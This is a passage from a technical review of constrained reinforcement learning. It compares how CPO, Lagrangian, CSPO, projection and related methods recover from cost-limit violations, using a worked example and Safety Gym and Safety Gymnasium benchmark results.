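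**CPO.** One update can remove at most √(2δs) ≈ 0.707 of cost, so CPO begins with recovery steps. Each one lowers the cost by 0.707 and the reward by 0.085. After six steps the cost is still 0.757 over the limit, just too much for an ordinary update to remove, so CPO takes a seventh recovery step. This leaves the cost 0.050 over the limit and the reward 0.594 below its starting value. The eighth update is an ordinary one, which brings the cost down to the limit and regains 0.107 of reward. After that the cost stays at the limit, and the reward passes its starting value at update 13.

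Suppose the Lagrangian method uses a learning rate of 0.05 for the policy and 0.02 for the multiplier λ, which starts at zero and is updated before the policy. Each policy update changes the cost by 0.15 − 1.25λ and the reward by 0.05 − 0.15λ. The first multiplier is 0.1, below the balancing value r/s = 0.12 at which the cost would stay constant, so the excess rises to 5.03. The cost gets under the limit at update 11, when λ is about 0.76, more than six times the balancing value, and the reward is 0.28 below its starting value.

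This loss is about half of CPO's, but the reward keeps falling until update 18, when it reaches its lowest point of −0.58, so the worst loss is almost the same as CPO's. The cost keeps dropping until λ is back near 0.12, and at update 21 the cost is 5.02 below the limit. By update 23 λ is zero, and the cost climbs slowly, crossing the limit again at update 55 and peaking 0.95 above it.

Adding a **proportional term**, 0.1 times the current excess, to the multiplier makes its first value 0.6 instead of 0.1, so the cost falls from the first update. The cost gets under the limit at update 9 and falls only 1.63 below it. The lowest reward is −0.36.

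The projection method reaches the limit in one update of length 1.006, about 7.1 times the trust-region radius, and loses 0.51 of reward. Its worst-case bound replaces δ with δ + c²/(2s) = 0.51, which multiplies the error term by √51, also about 7.1.

In this example, lowering the second parameter by 1.25 also removes the whole excess, and it leaves the reward unchanged. The recovery update in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* similarly takes the direction that lowers cost most among those that preserve reward. Here, a full trust-region step in that direction cuts the cost by 0.566 instead of 0.707. So recovery takes nine updates, including an ordinary one at the end, compared with eight for CPO.

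| Method | Update that first meets the limit | Total excess until then | Reward at that update | Lowest reward | Furthest below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8 | 20.2 | −0.49 | −0.59 | 0 |
| Lagrangian | 11 | 37.8 | −0.28 | −0.58 | 5.0 |
| Lagrangian with proportional term | 9 | 22.7 | −0.34 | −0.36 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 1 | 5.0 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Reward-preserving recovery | 9 | 24.6 | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |

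The total excess is the sum of the excess costs of all the policies used to gather data before the limit is met. It is almost twice as large for the plain Lagrangian run as for CPO.

The way a method preserves reward greatly affects its speed. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the full formula for ACPO's mixed recovery step, a weighted average of a unit step that lowers cost (weight t) and a unit step along the reward gradient (weight 1 − t). The printed formula subtracts both gradients, but the figures here assume that the reward term is meant to raise reward. With t = 0.625, the reward stays level, but the two steps partly cancel, so the mixed step is only half as long as the trust region allows and recovery takes 17 updates. Lengthening the mixed step to fill the trust region would bring this back to nine.

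### How far the example can be trusted

The ranking in the table depends on the step sizes. If the multiplier's learning rate is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the Lagrangian run gets under the limit at update 5, ahead of CPO, but its reward is already down by 0.62 and later falls by 0.93. If δ is 0.0001, as in the projection experiments of Yang and colleagues, CPO needs 70 recovery steps, while projection still needs one.

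The amount of work in an update also varies. PPO-based methods usually take many gradient steps on each batch of data, so a real Lagrangian run may change the policy much more per batch than the run above. For a physical robot, the number of unsafe episodes matters more than the number of updates.

The linear model also leaves out most of what makes recovery difficult. Its gradients never change, so recovery cannot stall at a local minimum of cost. It has no sampling noise, and its surrogate is exact at any distance, which overstates projection's performance more than any other method's. Real costs are also usually nonnegative, so if the limit were 4, a policy's cost could not fall 5 below it.

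A constant reward gradient describes a pretrained policy near a reward peak particularly poorly. Suppose the reward is instead −½(x² + y²), where x and y are the changes in the two parameters, and the cost stays as before. The nearest policy that meets the limit is at a distance of 1 and has a reward of −0.5, which is the highest reward any feasible policy can get.

CPO's recovery steps move straight toward that policy. The first loses only 0.01 of reward and the seventh loses 0.13. Ignoring the reward gradient does no harm here because the shortest path to the limit also loses the least reward. The Lagrangian run moves along the same line, so the two methods differ only in speed and overshoot. Real reward functions fall faster in some directions than in others, so a recovery step can lose more reward than necessary.

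For a randomly initialised policy, the main loss is training time. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods that enforce the constraint at every iteration because early training then reduces violations without improving performance. The reward figures in the table do not account for this lost time.

### CSPO's correction

Belouadah and colleagues presented constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), a Lagrangian variant, at ICML 2026. It adds a second penalty that responds immediately to the current excess over the cost limit and depends on how steeply the cost changes.

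The method starts from the shortest move that would bring the predicted cost to the limit. Measured as ordinary distance between parameters, that move is

Δθ = −(c/‖b‖²) b,

and its length is c/‖b‖. If the cost gradient b is large, a short move is enough and a strong correction would overshoot. If b is small, the policy has further to go. CSPO aims for a fraction α of this move, between 0 and 1, by adding the following penalty to the Lagrangian objective:

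(α/2) × max(0, predicted excess)² / ‖b‖².

The penalty has the same effect on the policy gradient as a larger multiplier:

λ_eff = λ + αc/‖b‖² when c > 0.

The extra term is zero below the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same solutions. The code adds a small constant to ‖b‖² to avoid dividing by zero, then clips and smooths the resulting weight because gradient estimates are noisy.

For a fixed cost gradient, the extra term is a proportional controller that acts only when the cost is above the limit. Its advantage over the proportional term in a PID rule is that it adjusts to the units of cost. If every cost is ten times larger, c and b both grow tenfold, but the correction to the parameters stays the same.

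In the two-parameter example, α = 0.85 adds 0.17 to the first multiplier. With the same learning rates as before, the cost gets under the limit at update 10, one update earlier than in the plain Lagrangian run, after a total excess of 31.1. The cost still falls 3.96 below the limit and the reward falls by 0.49, because the correction switches off at the limit and leaves the accumulated multiplier in place. The PID rule keeps its proportional term active when the cost is below the limit, where the term is negative and reduces the overshoot.

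The CSPO paper proves that a small enough policy step reduces the excess whenever the excess is above about G/α, where G is the product of the largest reward gradient and the largest cost gradient. This result suits training that starts in violation better than most results do, because it applies when the excess is large and holds even if λ is still zero. In the example, though, G is 5 and the threshold is 5.9, so the theorem does not cover the initial excess of 5. The cost still falls because the two gradients only partly conflict.

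The value of α sets how forcefully recovery begins. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for walking and swimming robots and 0.3 for navigation. On the PointGoal task, larger values restored safety faster but temporarily held back reward. They also tested an automatic rule that sets α to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. Under this rule, the Point robot with a cost of 60 and a limit of 25 would start with α = 1. The rule controlled cost about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently earn more reward.

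### Recovery times in the CSPO experiments

The CSPO paper measures time to safety as the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. It defines reward preservation as the return after recovery divided by the return before it, and measures violation frequency only over the epochs after the first 30% of training.

The experiments used nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. Each run lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, or 10 million steps in total. The recovery table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian (a version that uses the PID rule) and three other methods. APPO adds a quadratic penalty that does not depend on the steepness of the cost. FOCOPS works out the best next policy ignoring the neural network, then fits the network to it. CUP takes a reward step and then projects the policy back towards the limit.

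The table has no results for CPO, which appears only in the paper's comparison of final reward and cost. Each cell below gives time to safety in epochs, then reward preservation, then the number of violations.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | FOCOPS | CUP | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 / 1.00 / 66 | 7.1 / 1.00 / 112 | 4.1 / 1.00 / 116 | 21.5 / 0.99 / 215 | 9.3 / 0.98 / 98 | 6.5 / 0.99 / 144 |
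| PointButton | 3.7 / 0.96 / 104 | 5.1 / 0.98 / 83 | 5.2 / 0.94 / 145 | 9.5 / 1.00 / 130 | 12.2 / 0.97 / 126 | 5.0 / 1.01 / 125 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 / 1.00 / 117 | 7.2 / 1.00 / 141 | 4.4 / 0.99 / 135 | 39.5 / 1.03 / 201 | 9.9 / 1.01 / 118 | 6.1 / 0.99 / 148 |
| CarButton | 4.5 / 1.01 / 116 | 11.8 / 0.85 / 214 | 5.0 / 1.05 / 142 | 11.4 / 0.80 / 210 | 10.4 / 0.85 / 161 | 12.3 / 0.83 / 108 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 1.00 / 123 | 14.0 / 1.00 / 122 | 4.6 / 1.00 / 139 | 24.0 / 1.03 / 150 | 21.4 / 1.02 / 125 | 8.9 / 1.00 / 135 |
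| Humanoid | 4.9 / 1.01 / 101 | 9.7 / 1.01 / 140 | 4.2 / 1.00 / 135 | 8.1 / 1.03 / 79 | 6.3 / 1.06 / 36 | 6.5 / 1.00 / 124 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 1.00 / 40 | 26.3 / 1.01 / 110 | 3.2 / 1.00 / 84 | 35.7 / 1.02 / 117 | 30.5 / 1.02 / 90 | 9.3 / 1.00 / 118 |
| Hopper | 2.3 / 1.00 / 13 | 20.7 / 0.82 / 83 | 3.0 / 1.00 / 129 | 14.1 / 1.00 / 111 | 23.7 / 1.07 / 91 | 9.5 / 0.93 / 114 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 / 0.91 / 20 | 8.7 / 0.81 / 28 | 5.2 / 1.00 / 25 | 77.5 / 1.01 / 50 | 38.5 / 1.01 / 94 | 12.8 / 0.99 / 116 |

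CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, by a factor of 1.4 to 8.9. On PointGoal, CSPO took about 62,000 steps and PPO-Lagrangian took 142,000. Some of these averages are very uncertain. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 20.7 epochs on Hopper with a standard deviation of 15.0 across seeds, and FOCOPS averaged 77.5 epochs on Swimmer with a standard deviation of 76.1.

CSPO's speed seems to come mostly from responding to the current excess straight away, which APPO and the PID rule also do, and less from scaling by the cost gradient. APPO was the quickest method on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and it was within about an epoch of CSPO on most other tasks. The PID rule also beat PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks.

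Belouadah and colleagues attribute the slower recovery on some tasks to a steeper cost. On Humanoid, CSPO took 2.3 epochs to recover from violations where the cost gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large. They regard this as deliberate caution, since CSPO corrects less strongly where overshooting is more likely. Reward preservation was almost the same, at 1.00 and 0.99, so the benefit of that caution is hard to see in these figures.

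### Why these figures do not measure the initial violation

The recovery metrics average over all the violations in a run, and most of those probably happen near the limit, after the agent has been safe. The reported count of violations is probably the number of epochs above the limit. It cannot be the number of separate violations, because 214 of them lasting 11.8 epochs each would fill about 2,500 epochs, and the runs lasted 500. If so, CSPO's 66 violating epochs on PointGoal make up about 21 separate violations of 3.1 epochs each, and the initial one, if there was one, is a small part of the average.

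Five of the nine tasks limit speed, so those runs may well have started within the limit. Violation frequency excludes the first 150 epochs of every run, so an initial violation that ends by then does not affect it.

We would also expect reward preservation near 1 when a policy exceeds the limit only slightly. A policy with a cost of 27 needs only a slight change of behaviour to meet a limit of 25, whereas one that starts at 60 may have to give up much of what it does. The ratio is unreliable when returns are close to zero, as on CarButton, where the methods' final returns were mostly between −2 and 2. When returns are negative, a ratio below 1 indicates an improvement rather than a loss.

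The ratio also covers reward only up to the moment of recovery, so it leaves out any later overshoot. If the starting return in the two-parameter example were 10, reward preservation would be 0.97 for the Lagrangian run and 0.95 for CPO. The Lagrangian run would look better on reward, although both runs lose almost the same amount at their lowest point.

### Experiments that start above the limit

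Few published experiments deliberately start with a policy that violates the constraint. None appears to compare CPO and PPO-Lagrangian directly from the same violating policy while varying how far it initially exceeds the limit. Such a test could take one pretrained policy, impose several limits on it and measure the quantities in the first table above. The closest evidence is the multi-agent study by Gu and colleagues, in which a CPO variant and a Lagrangian variant both recovered from unsafe initial policies.

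Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, use the term "infeasible starting case" for when no policy in the initial trust region satisfies the constraints. They consider robots that must meet several constraints at once, such as limits on collisions, energy use and falls. A simple recovery rule lowers the cost of one violated constraint at a time, which can be slow, and progress on one constraint may undo progress on another.

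SDAC searches for the smallest step that reduces every violated cost while keeping the other constraints satisfied. It caps the required reduction for each constraint at what one trust-region step could achieve, so that a cost with a large gradient does not dominate. With a single constraint and a large excess, the result is exactly CPO's recovery step, and the two-parameter example would give the same path.

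Kim and colleagues prove that this recovery satisfies all the constraints in a finite number of updates, a guarantee that CPO's own theory lacks. The proof assumes that the trust region is small enough, that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, and that the costs are convex in the policy's parameters. Convexity rules out a local minimum above the limit, which is the main way that recovery can fail, but the costs are not generally convex in the parameters of a neural network policy.

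On walking tasks with several constraints, the next-best method took 1.93 times as many steps as SDAC to satisfy all of them. This comparison comes closer to measuring initial recovery than CSPO's averages do. But SDAC also reuses old data and estimates the whole distribution of costs instead of only the mean, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from its recovery rule.

Another indirect comparison comes from the projection experiments, which plotted reward against the cost accumulated over training. For the same improvement in reward, projection had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO on the point robot's Circle task and 15 times less on Gather. Yang and colleagues did not deliberately start the runs in violation, and the small trust region they used favoured projection.

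Work on learning from flawed baseline policies is closer to the pretrained case. Yang and colleagues study baselines that are mismatched to the constraint. Their method alternates between raising reward, staying close to the baseline policy and projecting onto the constraint. Across five control tasks, they report ten times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average than earlier methods. Neither figure measures recovery time, but the results suggest that a policy that breaks the constraint can still be useful to learn from.

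Some runs never get under the limit, and an average recovery time can hide this if it includes only violations that ended. In the *SafeExplorer* experiments with the fall cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met the limit only on HalfCheetah, where staying safe is easy. On the ant and on Go1, another four-legged robot, their final cost was up to 19 times the limit of 0.05, which means a fall in about 95% of episodes.

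*AutoCost* (2023) tested negative cost limits, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative, so training never gets under the limit. With a limit of −1, CPO optimised only cost and reached zero violations, but its performance dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero. This may be because, under its update rule, the multiplier already cannot fall when the limit is zero, and a negative limit only makes it rise faster.

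## Which approach holds the limit over a whole training run

Many of a Lagrangian method's intermediate policies exceed the limit, but in Safety Gym these methods still incurred much less cost over the whole training run than CPO did. The common summary, that CPO satisfies the constraint throughout training and a Lagrangian method satisfies it only at the end, is more accurate about Lagrangian methods than about CPO. CPO's theory supports the claim about CPO for a feasible start, and so did the 2017 experiments, but later benchmarks mostly contradict it.

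### The Safety Gym comparison

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on 18 constrained tasks. Three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with unsafe objects at two densities. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignored cost. The other three were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to TRPO's trust-region updates. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and each algorithm ran with three random seeds per task. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million.

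Ray and colleagues divided each result by unconstrained PPO's result on the same task so that they could average across tasks. The violation score is the final excess cost divided by PPO's, with a negative excess counted as zero. A score of 0 means the policy met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The cost rate covers every step of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
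|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

If unconstrained PPO finished a task with a cost of 125 against a limit of 25, the average scores in the table would put CPO at about 84 and TRPO-Lagrangian at about 27. The Lagrangian methods' small remaining violation may be noise, because the score counts runs that finish just above the limit without offsetting them with runs that finish just below it.

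CPO's average cost rate was 2.4 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian. The ratio was about 1.9 on Point, 2.2 on Car and 3.2 on Doggo. The cost rate is the most direct test of the common summary that CPO holds the limit from the beginning and the Lagrangian methods reach it only late. If that were true, CPO would have the lower rate.

A bad start alone could not produce a gap this large. A Point run has about 10,000 episodes, and CPO updates its policy after each batch of 30. If the first ten batches averaged a cost of 125 per episode, they would raise the average for the whole run by only 3 compared with batches at the limit. CPO's high cost rate must come mainly from violations that lasted beyond the start or returned later.

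CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but partly by exceeding the limit. Under Ray and colleagues' comparison rule, any agent that fails the constraint ranks below every agent that meets it. On the Point tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit closely and still earned 57% of PPO's return. On Doggo, neither approach succeeded. TRPO-Lagrangian kept its violation score to 0.019 but earned only 5% of PPO's return. CPO's violation score was 1.065, so it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignored cost.

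### Why CPO stayed above the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation error and conclude that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those used to test CPO before. Achiam reports in his thesis that the surrogate cost met the limit, so the optimisation worked as intended. He infers that the surrogate was a poor estimate of the true cost.

This also makes the line search an unlikely cause, because it checks each step against the same surrogate. A stricter search would not catch an error in that surrogate.

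Random errors would put some policies above the limit and others below it, so a persistent excess suggests that the surrogate kept underestimating the cost. Suppose the limit is 25, but a CPO update produces a policy with a cost of 45. The next update includes a correction for the measured excess of 20, but the new policy's cost is 45 again. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update, so repeated failures do not increase the penalty on cost.

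A Lagrangian method responds to the same error by increasing the pressure on cost until the measured cost comes down. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, a cost 20 above the limit adds 0.7 to the multiplier at every update. Achiam describes this more generally in terms of control theory, where the integral term, which adds up past errors, is needed to remove violations that would otherwise persist at convergence. This could explain why the Lagrangian methods met the limit even though they also relied on approximate estimates.

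CPO's high return, 78% of PPO's, also suggests that it was taking many ordinary updates while its true cost was above the limit. It would probably have earned less if it had taken recovery steps constantly. An exaggerated cost gradient, like the one in some of the 2017 runs, could cause this by ending recovery too early.

A change in the algorithm may be partly responsible. Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor that provided a safety margin in most of the 2017 runs. A margin can offset an error of constant size, but it would have to be about as large as the error, which varies between tasks. The omission is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 2017 CPO came close to the limit on the ant tasks even without the margin.

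The choice between PPO and TRPO affects constraint violation less than the choice between CPO and a Lagrangian method. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both build on TRPO, yet their violations differ by as much as those of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Ray and colleagues set the hyperparameters by hand for each class of algorithm and warn that the results do not show the best each class could do. A badly tuned multiplier would have made the Lagrangian methods look worse, so it cannot explain their low violation. But CPO might have done better with other settings, such as a more accurate cost estimator or a smaller trust region.

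### Achiam's turn to Lagrangian methods

Achiam was first author on the CPO paper and a co-author on the Safety Gym study, so he had good reason to want CPO to do well. In his thesis, he presents Safety Gym as the project that followed CPO and exposed its limits. He writes that this "inspires us to press in a different direction", which was a modified Lagrangian method.

With the ordinary Lagrangian multiplier update, cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. Achiam writes that these oscillations disqualify the method if the limit marks the margin before a catastrophe that must never happen. His remedy was the PID rule for the multiplier, which aimed to combine the reliability of Lagrangian methods across tasks with CPO's quick reactions.

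These oscillations are compatible with the low cost rates in the Safety Gym table because, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Consistent with this, Spoor and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian often exceeded the limit again after first reaching it. A Lagrangian method can therefore keep the average cost of a long run near the limit without keeping each policy's cost near it.

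The size of the swings depends on the multiplier's learning rate. In Achiam's experiments on one Doggo task, higher rates made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but very high rates also reduced the return. Belouadah and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with four initial multiplier values and four multiplier learning rates. High initial values often led to overly cautious policies, while low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. Costs also swung more when training was more sensitive to the learning rate. A comparison that uses one default setting for every task may therefore show a Lagrangian method at its best on some tasks and near its worst on others.

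### Navigation tasks and speed limits

Results from newer comparisons on Safety Gymnasium are more mixed. Belouadah and colleagues compared their own method, CSPO, with eleven others from the OmniSafe library, using five seeds and a limit of 25. The table below shows results from the last 100 of 500 epochs for seven of the nine tasks. The figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, with 95% confidence intervals for cost.

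| Task | Constraint | CPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian cost | CPO return | PPO-Lagrangian return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | unsafe areas | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 22.58 | 21.78 |
| PointButton | unsafe areas | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 24.1 ± 4.7 | 7.02 | 9.05 |
| CarGoal | unsafe areas | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 26.8 ± 2.0 | 26.67 | 27.70 |
| CarButton | unsafe areas | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 25.8 ± 2.2 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Ant | speed | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | 3,056 | 3,134 |
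| Humanoid | speed | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 25.5 ± 0.7 | 6,213 | 6,415 |
| Hopper | speed | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 22.6 ± 7.1 | 1,639 | 607 |

The cost intervals for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are clearly separate on four tasks. CPO had the higher cost on PointGoal and CarButton, both navigation tasks, and the lower cost on Ant and Humanoid, where the constraint is a speed limit. On Ant and Humanoid, its cost stayed well within the limit and its return was only about 3% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's.

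Hopper does not fit this pattern, because CPO finished above the speed limit's cost budget and PPO-Lagrangian below it, although the intervals overlap. PPO-Lagrangian's lower cost may also be weak evidence of how well it controls the constraint, since its return was little more than a third of CPO's and varied greatly. PointButton is an exception among the navigation tasks, because CPO finished exactly at the limit. PPO-Lagrangian also failed to hold the limit on Swimmer, another task with a speed limit, where its final cost was 30.5.

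Across the seven tasks, CPO's final cost was on average 4.0 above or below the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 1.4 above or below it. This is consistent with errors in the surrogate pushing CPO above the limit on some tasks and below it on others. A Lagrangian multiplier corrects errors in both directions.

C-TRPO, the trust-region method with a built-in barrier, shows a similar split in the same experiments. Its final cost was below 25 on all five tasks with speed limits but above 25 on three of the four navigation tasks, including 34.8 on CarButton. The difficulty with navigation therefore does not seem specific to how CPO solves the update. C-TRPO's average cost over all nine tasks was 22.9, so the average alone would not show the three failures.

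A method whose average cost is close to the limit can still violate it often during training. If the cost fluctuates around the limit of 25, the method exceeds it about half the time, while a method that fluctuates around 19 may rarely do so. Belouadah and colleagues recorded 122 violations for PPO-Lagrangian on Ant, where its final average cost was 24.3. If these count epochs, it exceeded the limit in 35% of the 350 epochs they examined. They do not report the same count for CPO, but its larger margin on Ant and Humanoid makes it plausible that it held the limit more consistently than PPO-Lagrangian did late in training.

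### Where the runs began

A run's final cost does not show whether it started in violation. A run that starts at 60 and takes weeks of robot time to come down can finish at 25, and so can a run that starts at 5 and approaches the limit from below. The result tables of Ray and colleagues and Belouadah and colleagues do not include the cost of the first batch or epoch. Their learning curves plot cost against training time, but neither comparison groups its tasks by starting cost or reports separate results for runs that began above the limit.

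The task gives some indication of whether training will start in violation. Ant and Humanoid have speed limits, which an untrained robot is unlikely to break. Navigation tasks are less predictable, because whether the first policy exceeds the limit of 25 depends on how far the robot wanders and how many hazards are nearby. The Safety Gym designers built Doggo so that random actions would make it travel, which could take it into hazards before it has learned anything. The Point robot is also easy to move.

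This makes CPO's results harder to interpret. CPO held the limit best on the tasks that probably began with a feasible policy, which is the case its theory covers. It may have violated the limit on navigation tasks because it recovers poorly from a bad start, or because cost is harder to predict when it comes from entering small areas than when it comes from moving too fast. If the second explanation is right, CPO would drift above the limit even from a safe start.

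The length of the runs favours the second explanation. CPO had about 333 updates on each Point and Car task in Safety Gym, and about 1,667 on each Doggo task. If the recovery steps work as predicted, CPO should not need that many updates to correct a start a few dozen units above the limit. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could run CPO on the same navigation task from a cautious policy and from a policy trained only for reward, then compare the costs it settles at.

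### How far to trust the comparisons

Researchers proposing a new method ran most of these comparisons. The 2017 results that favoured CPO came from the paper that introduced it. Belouadah and colleagues also tested their own method against older ones, and so did the developers of C-TRPO and FCPO. The Safety Gym study deserves more weight here because its purpose was to introduce a benchmark, and its main negative result was for an algorithm that one of its authors had invented.

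Papers about newer methods usually use both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian as baselines, so their authors have little reason to favour one over the other, but they may also have little reason to tune either carefully. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's correction strength separately for navigation and for walking or swimming robots, but gave PPO-Lagrangian the same initial multiplier and learning rate on every task. Achiam warns in his thesis that gaps between deep learning methods often come from "subtle and undeclared differences in tuning".

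Differences in training settings can affect a comparison even when a paper reports them. In the CSPO experiments, PPO-Lagrangian could change the policy by a KL divergence of up to 0.02 per update, while CPO was limited to 0.01. The two methods also used different batch sizes and different learning rates for the networks that estimate future reward and cost. Differences in their results may therefore not come only from how each method handles the constraint.

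*GUARD*, a benchmark by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), implements CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and several other methods on the same TRPO code, with the same network size and training procedure. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in cost to the constraint method. It does not settle how to tune TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, which CPO does not have, and a trust region that suits one method may still handicap another.

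Different cost limits are another reason studies disagree. Ray and colleagues used 25 for every task. Achiam's later experiments with the PID rule used 25 on one Point task, 50 on a Car task and up to 200 on a Doggo task. A method that controls cost well with a limit of 200 may not do so with a limit of 25, particularly if the robot has to learn to walk at the same time.

Results can differ between studies even on nominally identical tests. On CarButton with a limit of 25, Milosevic and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, only the Lagrangian method with a PID rule met the limit. Belouadah and colleagues report a final cost of 32.7 for the same method on the task of that name, which is at least 7.7 higher. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian differ by 7.5 on CarButton, so a gap of that size on a single benchmark may reflect the implementation as much as the algorithm.

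## Whether early violations can be avoided and whether they matter

CPO kept to its cost limit best on tasks where training probably began with a feasible policy. Its defenders can therefore respond to the poor results elsewhere by proposing to start with a feasible policy and use CPO to improve it within the limit. An engineer may already have such a policy, or may train one by lowering cost alone. A third option is to loosen the limit until the current policy meets it, then tighten it during training.

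Legged robots are a hard case for this reply. An untrained robot soon falls, hits the ground with its body and may push its joints past their speed and torque limits. *CaT* (2024), a study of four-legged walking with many constraints, suggests that the robot always violates some of them at the start of training.

### What a known safe policy makes possible

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, guarantees zero violation with high probability. It needs a policy whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit d and, in its basic form, the value of c₀. The agent does not know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities, but because there are finitely many states and actions, it can count how often it has tried each action in each state.

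Before each episode, the algorithm adds a margin to its cost estimate for every action. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step of the episode. The agent runs the safe policy until this pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

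The waiting period can be extremely long. One example is a problem with 20 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, in which the safe policy's cost is one unit below the limit. For 95% confidence over a billion episodes, the formulas require the agent to run the safe policy for nearly 600 million episodes before it may try anything else, even if that policy always follows the same path.

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) report the same tendency in practice. When they implemented OptPess-LP, it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches, and they call its performance "singularly bad". DOPE also begins with a safe policy of known cost and keeps the pessimistic cost estimate, but it encourages exploration by adding a reward bonus for rarely tried actions and planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. This improves the bound on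 lost reward by a factor of √|S|, where |S| is the number of states, or about 4.5 in the example above. For both algorithms, the main term of the bound is inversely proportional to d − c₀, so the bound is large when the safe policy barely meets the limit and leaves the agent little room to learn.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm is a primal-dual method that bounds total violation instead of preventing it. It needs only c₀, a cost that is below the limit d and that some policy is known to achieve. The algorithm starts with a limit tighter than d and relaxes it towards d as training continues.

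The bound is on net violation, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. It can also be very large. In the same example, its leading term is 3.2 billion, ignoring logarithms and constant factors, while the maximum cost of an episode is 10. The bound would therefore allow more than 300 million episodes at the maximum cost.

Training that starts from a random policy cannot be guaranteed to avoid violations, because that policy may already exceed the limit. Bura and colleagues state that knowing a safe policy is necessary if the constraint must always hold. The theory is also hard to apply to a legged robot, because the algorithm needs a finite list of states to count and the robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. An engineer with a safe hand-written controller could still train a network to imitate it, but neither theorem would apply to that network.

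### Lowering cost before seeking reward

An engineer without a safe policy can train one by ignoring reward until the cost is within the limit. CPO's recovery steps do this automatically. What the agent learns from this warm-up depends on whether doing nothing satisfies the constraint.

Suppose the Point robot averages 60 costly steps against a limit of 25, and its cost is proportional to how much it moves. Cutting its movement to 42% of its original level brings it to the limit. If the warm-up stops there, the robot still moves and can learn the task, but if the warm-up runs for a fixed number of updates, the robot may end up motionless. It may then rarely find rewarding behaviour again, especially if its actions have also become less random.

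The form of the cost also matters. A cost for exceeding a speed limit is zero at every speed below the limit, so reducing that cost doesn't push the robot to slow down once it is under the limit. A cost on average torque, in contrast, can keep falling until the motors do nothing.

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, show how easily pressure to reduce cost can prevent a robot from learning its task. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, to follow speed commands on flat ground while keeping its joint speeds below 6 radians per second. For most algorithms they set the cost limit to zero, so an initial policy that ever exceeded the joint speed limit would start in violation. They compared five algorithms but left out CPO because of the computation it needs. The table shows each algorithm's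 best run. The prefix "N-" marks versions that put reward and cost advantages on the same scale, so that a penalty weight means the same thing on every task.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 |

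Each constrained algorithm kept at least 89% of the unconstrained reward in its best run, but some other settings failed completely. With the multiplier setting fixed at −1.5, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 25.05 with 4.42 violations per episode. With the setting fixed at −0.5, it earned 1.81 with 0.06 violations. The code converts these settings to positive numbers, so the actual multipliers were probably about 0.20 and 0.47. If so, slightly more than doubling the multiplier removed almost all the reward.

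Four of the five FOCOPS settings also gave rewards below 5 and almost no violations. Lee and colleagues do not say whether these robots stood still or collapsed, but either would keep joint speeds low.

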